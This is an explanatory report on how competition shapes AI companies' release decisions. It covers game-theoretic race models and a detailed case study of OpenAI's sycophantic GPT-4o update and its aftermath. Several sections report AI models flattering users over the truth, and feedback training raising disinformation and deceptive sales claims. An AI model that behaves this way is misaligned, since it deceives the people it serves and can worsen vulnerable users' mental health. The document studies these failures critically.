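# How competition pushes AI companies to keep risky capabilities switched on, and what pushes back

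## What switching a capability on means, and how competition bears on the decision

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models and sell access to them through chat apps and through interfaces that other businesses use to build software. What a user can do with a model depends partly on its training and partly on what the company decides afterwards: which model to release, to whom, with which features, and which requests the model should refuse. A company switches a capability on when it makes a model, mode or feature available, or loosens a restriction on one. It keeps the capability on when it does not reverse that step after a warning from its own testers, its users or a regulator.

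Some of these capabilities are both useful and risky. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who break into it. A company that withholds such a capability may lose customers to a rival that offers it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions", meaning pressure to outpace rival companies or countries, can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

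### The settings a company controls

The coarsest setting is the model version. A company decides when to replace one version with another and whether users may keep the old one. A small update to an existing model can change how it treats hundreds of millions of people overnight, though frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, get most of the attention. Companies often try an update first in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares how they respond. But these tests measure what people like in the moment, and people may like sycophancy, a model's tendency to put flattering and agreeing with users ahead of the truth or their interests.

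A version has optional modes, such as voice conversation or image editing, which a user turns on. The default is the setting a user gets without choosing one. Since many people never open a settings menu, turning a risky option on by default can matter more than adding the option.

Companies also decide how strict a model's safeguards are. A safeguard is any measure that limits what a released model will do or who can use it, including monitoring and access checks. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they add filters, usually smaller models that scan the main model's inputs and outputs. A filter has a cut-off score, and a stricter setting blocks more misuse but also more innocent requests. A company can therefore loosen the limits on a capability by changing that score, without launching anything.

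A company also chooses who gets access. In a staged release, it gives a model first to selected users and later to wider groups. It can also ask for proof of age or profession. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by running code, browsing websites or sending messages. For these, the company decides which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. Each request for approval is a chance to catch a mistake, but it is an interruption, which customers buy agents largely to avoid.

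### Who decides, and under what rules

Several groups inside a company are usually involved in a release. Product teams propose it and are responsible for growth. Safety teams test the model for dangerous abilities and check the safeguards for weaknesses, while policy teams write the rules on permitted use. Executives settle disagreements, and the board oversees the executives.

Companies publish two kinds of documents that are meant to constrain this process. A safety framework sets out the company's rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. It typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. It may also contain a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing models if those safeguards are not ready. A system card is published with a model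 and reports the model's safety tests. Outsiders who want to know whether a company followed its framework mostly have to rely on the system card, which the same company wrote.

The company also writes the framework and can revise it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0. It has sections on risk reports and their external review, and an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

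Ownership determines who can overrule the executives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, a trust of financially disinterested trustees elects a majority of the board. A company that the co-founders control holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the arrangement less reassuring, pointing out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Either way, ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so any stock market pressure on Anthropic to release more would have to come through the share price and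 the cost of raising money.

### The money at stake

The market is large enough that even small shifts of customers between companies matter. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users, after missing its target of reaching that number early in the year. US media attributed the miss to rising competition, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

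Its revenue is less certain. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion a year, the same as two months before and about 20% below its internal expectations. But Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had put annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion at the end of September. The two figures cannot both be right if they measure the same quantity. A run rate is an informal measure that projects revenue from a shorter period, perhaps a month, over a full year, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own. The trend is better evidence than the level, though it rests on anonymous sources.

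OpenAI more clearly needs money. It expects to burn $45 billion this year and has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, though a source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the last quarter. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, so it will be trying to attract investors for most of the coming year.

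Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times that of a year earlier, and more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months. It went public first, listing on Nasdaq on November 19, and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its market value peaked above $2 trillion that day. Two weeks later, its shares were 45% above the offer price, Forlini reports. The order of listing may itself have mattered. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* recounts that when Anthropic first filed, analysts argued that investors might not have the appetite for two such offerings at once.

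Anthropic still faces competitive pressure despite its success. By Mowshowitz's account, it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, but had $131 billion in hand before its listing, and it told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models come to drive the development of better models. Google competes with Anthropic for customers, but it was also a cornerstone investor in the listing, alongside the chipmakers Nvidia and TSMC, according to *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026). Google therefore stands to gain when Anthropic does well.

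How much competition affects a release decision depends on how easily customers can leave. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, the chief executive of the company Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". It also reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, according to data from the payments company Ramp. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, suggests that customers are harder to lose. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but says businesses have built Anthropic's coding tool so deeply into their systems for testing software and proving compliance that swapping the underlying model does not displace the tool.

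Both can be true of different customers. Someone using a chat app can install another in a minute, but a bank that has rebuilt its software department around one vendor can't switch that quickly. But customers' recent moves between companies have mostly followed the quality and price of models. Early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and the Journal attributes OpenAI's flat autumn at least partly to the model's poor reception. This is good evidence that a company loses customers to rivals when its product is weak, but much thinner evidence that strictness has the same effect.

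### A game with two companies

Competition can lead two companies to a result that neither company wants. In this example, each company decides whether to offer a risky feature. The numbers are invented and stand for profit.

| | Rival withholds | Rival offers |
|---|---|---|
| **Company withholds** | 10 (rival 10) | 5 (rival 14) |
| **Company offers** | 14 (rival 5) | 8 (rival 8) |

If the rival withholds the feature, the company earns 10 by withholding it too and 14 by offering it, because it draws customers away from the rival. If the rival offers the feature, the company earns 5 by withholding it and 8 by offering it. Offering is better in both cases, so the company does not need to guess what its rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both offer the feature and each earns 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had withheld it.

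Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. It is the simplest collective action problem, a situation in which every party would gain if all held back, but any party that holds back alone loses. Two executives who would both prefer a market without the feature will both launch it, even if neither is reckless, unless something changes their incentives.

A penalty can change which choice is better. Let L be the expected cost, in fines, damages or lost trust, to any company that offers the feature. If its rival withholds, a company earns 14 − L by offering and 10 by withholding, so withholding is better only if L is above 4. If its rival offers, it earns 8 − L by offering and 5 by withholding, so withholding is better once L is above 3. Withholding is therefore better in both cases only when L exceeds 4. When L is between 3 and 4, the stable result is that one company offers the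 feature and the other withholds it. At L = 3.5, for example, the company that offers earns 10.5 and would earn 10 by withholding, while the company that withholds earns 5 and would earn 4.5 by offering.

L is an expected cost, the size of the penalty times the chance of having to pay it. If companies expect to pay it for only one risky launch in ten, the penalty has to exceed 40, nearly three times what the lone seller earns. The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If L is 5 for one and zero for the other, the first withholds and earns 5 while the second offers and earns 14. A company that makes a binding promise its rivals have not made is in the same position as the first company.

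The example assumes that both companies lose when both offer the feature, perhaps because it leads to scandals and gives neither a lasting advantage. That isn't true of some features. If a feature brought new customers to the whole industry, both companies might earn 12 by offering it, and they would face no dilemma even if it hurt users or bystanders. Such a case calls for outside rules, because the companies would gain nothing from a pact to hold back. The example also covers only one round. Real companies compete repeatedly, and one may hold back today because it expects the other to match its choice.

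### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In the two-company game, each company can only choose yes or no. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race in which teams choose how much safety to give up. They studied how the outcome changes with the number of teams and how much the teams know about one another.

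In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters to winning. When it is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions.

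Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the reduction also adds a risk of disaster, ε/n, in the races the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness, while the reward for carelessness stays the same.

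When every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins, but its lead over the runner-up, Δ, limits how careful it can be. If the leader sets its safety level at s, the runner-up could still overtake it by dropping its own safety to just under s − Δ. The runner-up gains from this only if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore raise s to at most Δ/e, which is proportional to its lead, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

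There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability and the weaker ones gamble. Putting μ = 2 into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | No one knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

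In the model, the danger is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's strength, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Private information can be safer or more dangerous than open information, depending on the model's parameters. Open information can be safer when enmity and the reward for skill are both low. Adding teams nearly always raises the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own strength and skill counts for a lot, because a larger field then makes it more likely that the winner is a strong team with no need to take risks. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

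AI companies today are closer to the last column than to the first, since they publish benchmark scores and journalists report their revenue within weeks. The percentages should not be taken as forecasts, though. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged leaving out fuzzy information, unequal enmities and any process unfolding over time. Their race has one finish line and one winner, while actual companies share a market and release new models every few months. The model also has no regulator or customers. Commenters in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposed adding a regulator and argued that developers need some safety for a product to work at all.

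One simplification has the opposite effect and probably makes companies look more careful about everyday harms than their incentives would make them. In the model, a careless team that causes a disaster loses everything, so even a ruthless team has a reason to be careful. But when a chatbot harms a user, the user bears most of the loss.

### Forces that favour restraint, and the cost of too much of it

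Refusing to allow a risky use can improve a company's reputation. After Anthropic declined to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, Axios reported. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also listed the dispute among its risks for investors, saying it could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection. Large contracts are worth more than a few days of enthusiastic downloads, and the customers who hold them may dislike a supplier being in a public fight even when they agree with it.

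Business customers push toward caution by paying for software that works as it should. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, analyst Harrison Rolfes says one of Anthropic's main hurdles is keeping users' trust in the accuracy of its models. This pressure works well against errors a customer would notice, but does much less to stop a model from giving a stranger dangerous help, because the customer never sees it.

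In the two-company game, L stands for liability. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. That risk makes shareholders more careful, but only up to a point. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the penalty it expects for the very worst outcomes is smaller than the damage, and liability deters those outcomes least.

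Restricting a capability can also harm people with good reasons to use it. A nurse who asks about lethal doses, or an engineer testing her own company's defences, gets no help from a model that refuses whatever sounds alarming. Anthropic has built filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. In an early evaluation, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they used a good deal of computing power and refused some harmless requests, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). A later version needed only about 1% more computing power than running without filters, and it rarely refused harmless requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the results suggest that some of the conflict between safety and usefulness is an engineering problem, and that a company which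 loosens a crude filter may simply be fixing a mistake.

### Telling competition from ordinary profit-seeking

A company with no rivals would still want more users, longer conversations and higher revenue, and might release a risky feature to get them. Evidence that a release made money, or that executives hoped it would, therefore does not show that competition caused the release. Executives also often make general remarks about a race, but these do not show it either, because they fit any decision equally well.

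Each case is tested by whether the evidence mentions or tracks rivals: documents that name them, a release timed to a rival's launch, or rules that refer to what rivals do. OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 meets this test. *Google raises AI stakes as OpenAI struggles to stay on top* (Wrede, 2025) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly sent that internal message after Google's Gemini 3 had outscored OpenAI's models, and that industry insiders described OpenAI's next launch as a reply to Google. Anthropic's revised policy also meets the test, because a clause quoted by Axios says the company will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

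Such evidence varies in strength. An internal message written before a decision is stronger evidence than a risk warning in a share prospectus, where lawyers try to list every possible danger. Timing alone is weak evidence, because companies now launch models so often that any release falls close to a competitor's. A rule that mentions rivals proves that the company planned for competition, though the company may never have used the rule. Rivals can also affect the safety assessment. If a company judges a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what rivals' available models already pose, it can find a model too dangerous in March and acceptable in June without having changed the model. Most internal messages never become public, so fear of a rival may have decided the matter even in a case that fails the test.

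## GPT-4o: the ChatGPT update that users preferred and OpenAI withdrew

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat app. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to the model on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because the new version flattered people so heavily. An A/B test had suggested that users liked this version, but some of OpenAI's testers had objected to it before the release.

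Two accounts cover the decision. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

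### How OpenAI chose the April version

Updates like this one combine many small changes to a model's training. OpenAI's engineers test the changes separately, merge them and then review the combined model. In early 2025 the review consisted of automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and an A/B test on a small number of users. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage, although its published rules discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

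According to employees, engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. When they tested these on users, a version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI has confirmed only that the testers seemed to like the model, though it says its A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things.

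Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the app. He said the move was controversial among colleagues who cared whether a demonstration impressed people, not whether they kept using it. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

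Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, raised the objection. One member said the team had found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI describes a weaker warning, saying that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion was never included in the formal test results.

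OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores and satisfied users because a few experts disliked the feel of it. It released HH and a week later admitted this was a mistake.

Neither account connects the choice to a rival. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI as competing directly with Google and under enormous pressure to justify its valuation, but only as general background. The evidence for April therefore shows that OpenAI wanted people to use its product more, which a company without rivals might also want.

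### How a thumbs-up can teach a model to flatter

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, OpenAI trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like the answer. How the model behaves after training depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

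For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer earns 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.3w. Training therefore favours the candid answer when w is below one third and the flattering answer when w is above it. If w starts at zero and two changes to the training each add 0.2, the candid answer stays ahead by 0.74 to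 0.66 after either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68 after both.

Something similar may explain why OpenAI's engineers missed the problem. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI initially thought that they may have made the model more sycophantic only when combined.

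OpenAI staff gave broadly the same explanation at the time. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said the company had not built in enough nuance when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, also blamed the system message the update launched with, standing instructions to the model that he said had unintended effects.

### The version that OpenAI restored

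Users began complaining right away. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system message to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called its failure to announce the update a communication error and said it had expected the change to be subtle. However, Sam Altman had told his followers on X that the update improved the model's intelligence and personality.

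The restored version was less sycophantic than HH but still sycophantic, though OpenAI described it as more balanced. The reporters identify it as GG, released in late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It withdrew HH, which had embarrassed it, but kept GG as the default for hundreds of millions of people.

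This second decision has received much less attention than the first, but it probably mattered more, because HH was available for only a few days and sycophantic versions remained the default until August. OpenAI also had some warning, since in March Altman and other leaders had received many puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, and several families have sued the company.

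Those cases cannot show how often a sycophantic model makes someone ill, since some of these people might have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI could not have known the rate either, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material.

### Whether people prefer a model that agrees with them

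The April A/B test compared a few versions of one model. If people prefer agreeable models in general, any company that trains its model not to flatter gives rivals a chance to win over its users.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy was. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in every post chosen, but on average the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The models came from several developers, and the GPT-4o version tested dated from November 2024, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI and existed before HH.

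The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people read a dispute and an AI's verdict on it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. People who got the sycophantic version rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

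However, the comparison model in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Most people would rather go back to a model that sides with them than to one that condemns them, so flattery's advantage over a balanced answer is probably smaller than 13%.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison. In the study, 500 people held short conversations with three unlabelled models: a sycophantic one, a neutral one that offered several perspectives, and one that challenged the user. When asked which model they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who preferred the challenging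 model tended to value its objectivity.

In another of their experiments, 391 people rated the support they received from either a sycophantic or a neutral model. The sycophantic model scored higher on emotional support and on making people feel valued, but not measurably higher on useful information, so its appeal doesn't seem to come from better advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants in the AI groups discussed personal matters with an assigned model every other day. By the end, those with the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends or family. They did not spend less time with other people, but they rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The effect on satisfaction is small, but three weeks is short compared with how long people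 keep using a chatbot.

However, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found no relation between how sycophantic people considered a chatbot overall and whether they intended to use it (a correlation of −0.01, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). The paper introduced a questionnaire that divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Intention to use the chatbot fell with perceived obsequiousness (correlations of about −0.2) and rose with perceived excitement (about 0.3).

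That distinction may help explain what happened in April. The A/B testers could have enjoyed HH's enthusiasm, while the people who complained on social media noticed its flattery, though the complainers may also just have been unusual users. If the two groups were reacting to different traits, a company competing for users has a reason to remove the embarrassing flattery and keep the warmth, which may be harder to recognise as a problem.

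All these studies asked people what they would do, and none counted how often people chose to return to a chatbot. The best evidence of actual behaviour is still what the four employees said about HH.

### What OpenAI and MIT learned about heavy users

Before the April update, OpenAI had begun to study whether frequent use of ChatGPT was good for people. The idea went back to advanced voice mode, a more humanlike way of talking to ChatGPT that OpenAI demonstrated in May 2024. Some early external testers told the chatbot that they would miss it.

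In *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab summarise two studies they ran. In one, OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions automatically, without staff reading them, and compared the results with survey answers from more than 4,000 users. In the other, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for about a month. The researchers randomly assigned them to conditions including text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice, and tracked their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

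The engaging voice did not leave people worse off than the neutral voice or text. Voice users did better than others when they used ChatGPT briefly each day and worse when they used it for long periods. The clearest pattern was that people who spent the most time with ChatGPT had the worst outcomes on average, whichever version they used.

That does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since participants chose how long to talk and lonelier people may talk for longer. Emotional conversation was not clearly to blame either. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but with less emotional dependence at moderate levels of use, while non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users.

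The researchers found that emotional use of ChatGPT was rare and concentrated in a small group, and warned that its effects might not show up in figures for the whole platform. This matters for release decisions because an A/B test that reports average satisfaction can hide harm to a small group in the same way. A version that pleases 99 users and harms the hundredth can win the test. If the hundredth user responds by talking to ChatGPT for five hours a day, the extra usage will count in the version's favour.

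At least one employee had worried about this much earlier. Gretchen Krueger worked on policy research at OpenAI, whose technology another company, Replika, had used to build chatbot companions. After people grew attached to these companions, Krueger tested in 2020 how the technology handled questions about suicide and eating disorders. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

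### Moloch's Bargain: training models to win an audience

Training a model on thumbs-up ratings teaches it to produce what its audience likes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what else changes when a model is trained this way on the preferences of customers, voters or social media users.

They took two small open models, Qwen and Llama, with about eight billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item a model wrote two texts, and 20 simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the text that most of this audience had preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each text. Another OpenAI model checked 1,024 new texts per task for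 harmful content before and after training. These are the shares it flagged with text feedback:

| Content flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
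| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product page listed no material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The increases look larger in relative terms. El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Its false sales pitches rose from about nine in 1,024 to about thirteen. The gains in popularity were modest too. After the same training, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's about 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie.

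The link between winning and deceiving is also weaker than the title implies. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but won hardly any more customers, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods.

A simulated audience may not behave like a real one. El and Zou checked this only for Llama's sales pitches, where human judges preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). That supports the claim that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't test whether people would keep buying from a seller who had misled them.

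Each model in this experiment competed against its own alternative answers, not against a rival company's model. The results therefore show what can happen when a developer trains on an audience's choices, whatever the developer's reason for doing so. Competition matters if it makes developers rely more heavily on such training, and any evidence of that has to come from what OpenAI did later in 2025.

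### GPT-5, and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 as the new default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. GPT-5 validated users less and challenged delusional thinking.

Many users protested. Some found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Within days Altman announced that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI later said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

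Bringing GPT-4o back as an option was less risky than leaving it as the default, because the hundreds of millions of people who never chose a model now got GPT-5. But the people who sought out GPT-4o were probably those most attached to it. They were also paying customers who could cancel. OpenAI has not said whether it feared losing them to another company, and no staff member's account of the episode mentions it, so this is weak evidence about competition.

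After GPT-5's release, OpenAI also analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, those rates amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

### "Code Orange" and "code red"

In October 2025 Turley sent all employees an urgent message declaring a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

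OpenAI has not published the message. If the employees reported it accurately, it is the best evidence in the episode that competition affected safety. An executive wrote it for colleagues, not the public, and linked pressure from rivals to the weak appeal of a safer model. It does not prove that OpenAI then made the model less safe. The employees did not say which product changes followed, and a company can win daily users with faster answers or better search.

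That same month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could now relax some restrictions. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "quirky", and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations.

On December 1, Altman raised OpenAI's alert level to "code red". The company uses yellow, orange and red to mark how urgently it needs to improve its products, according to Quartz. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Google had released Gemini 3 in November and that its Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website had fallen in November.

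In his memo, Altman asked for a faster, more reliable and more personalised ChatGPT and postponed other work, including advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant, according to the Associated Press (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal. Advertising would have brought in money that OpenAI badly needed. A company with no rivals would have had little reason to delay it, so the delay suggests that fear of losing users to Google, not just a wish for revenue, set the priorities.

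In public, OpenAI's executives played this down. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called a code red a standard way for businesses to sharpen their focus, according to Fortune (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, said that the next model, GPT-5.2, had been in development for months and that its December release was not directly related to the alert, though the extra resources had helped. That is plausible, since a frontier model takes longer than two weeks to build. The launch date is therefore weak evidence of Google's influence, which is clearer from the memo.

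*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), the Journal's fuller story, described Altman as putting mass popularity ahead of more ambitious research. According to Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, he wanted "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI to top LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. Tangermann concludes that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if that meant more sycophancy.

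This goes further than the reported memo, which doesn't mention sycophancy. User signals can improve a model in harmless ways, and OpenAI had learned something from April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation of the failed update, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But seven months after the update, Altman was asking staff to win on LM Arena, which measures the kind of immediate preference that had misled the company in April.

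The alerts did not fully achieve their purpose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Early in 2026, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though business and education customers could use it in their own custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI. When it announced the decision, OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, or roughly 100,000 people according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

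The percentage understates demand, because only paying customers had been able to choose GPT-4o since August. Some of them begged Altman to keep it, and a few tried to build their own versions through OpenAI's interface for software developers, where the model was still available.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o without citing safety. It said that nearly everyone had moved on and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered what people had liked about the old model, including controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". OpenAI therefore gave up little by retiring GPT-4o. In August, when many more people wanted the model, the company had brought it back within days.

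### Healthy engagement and the later models

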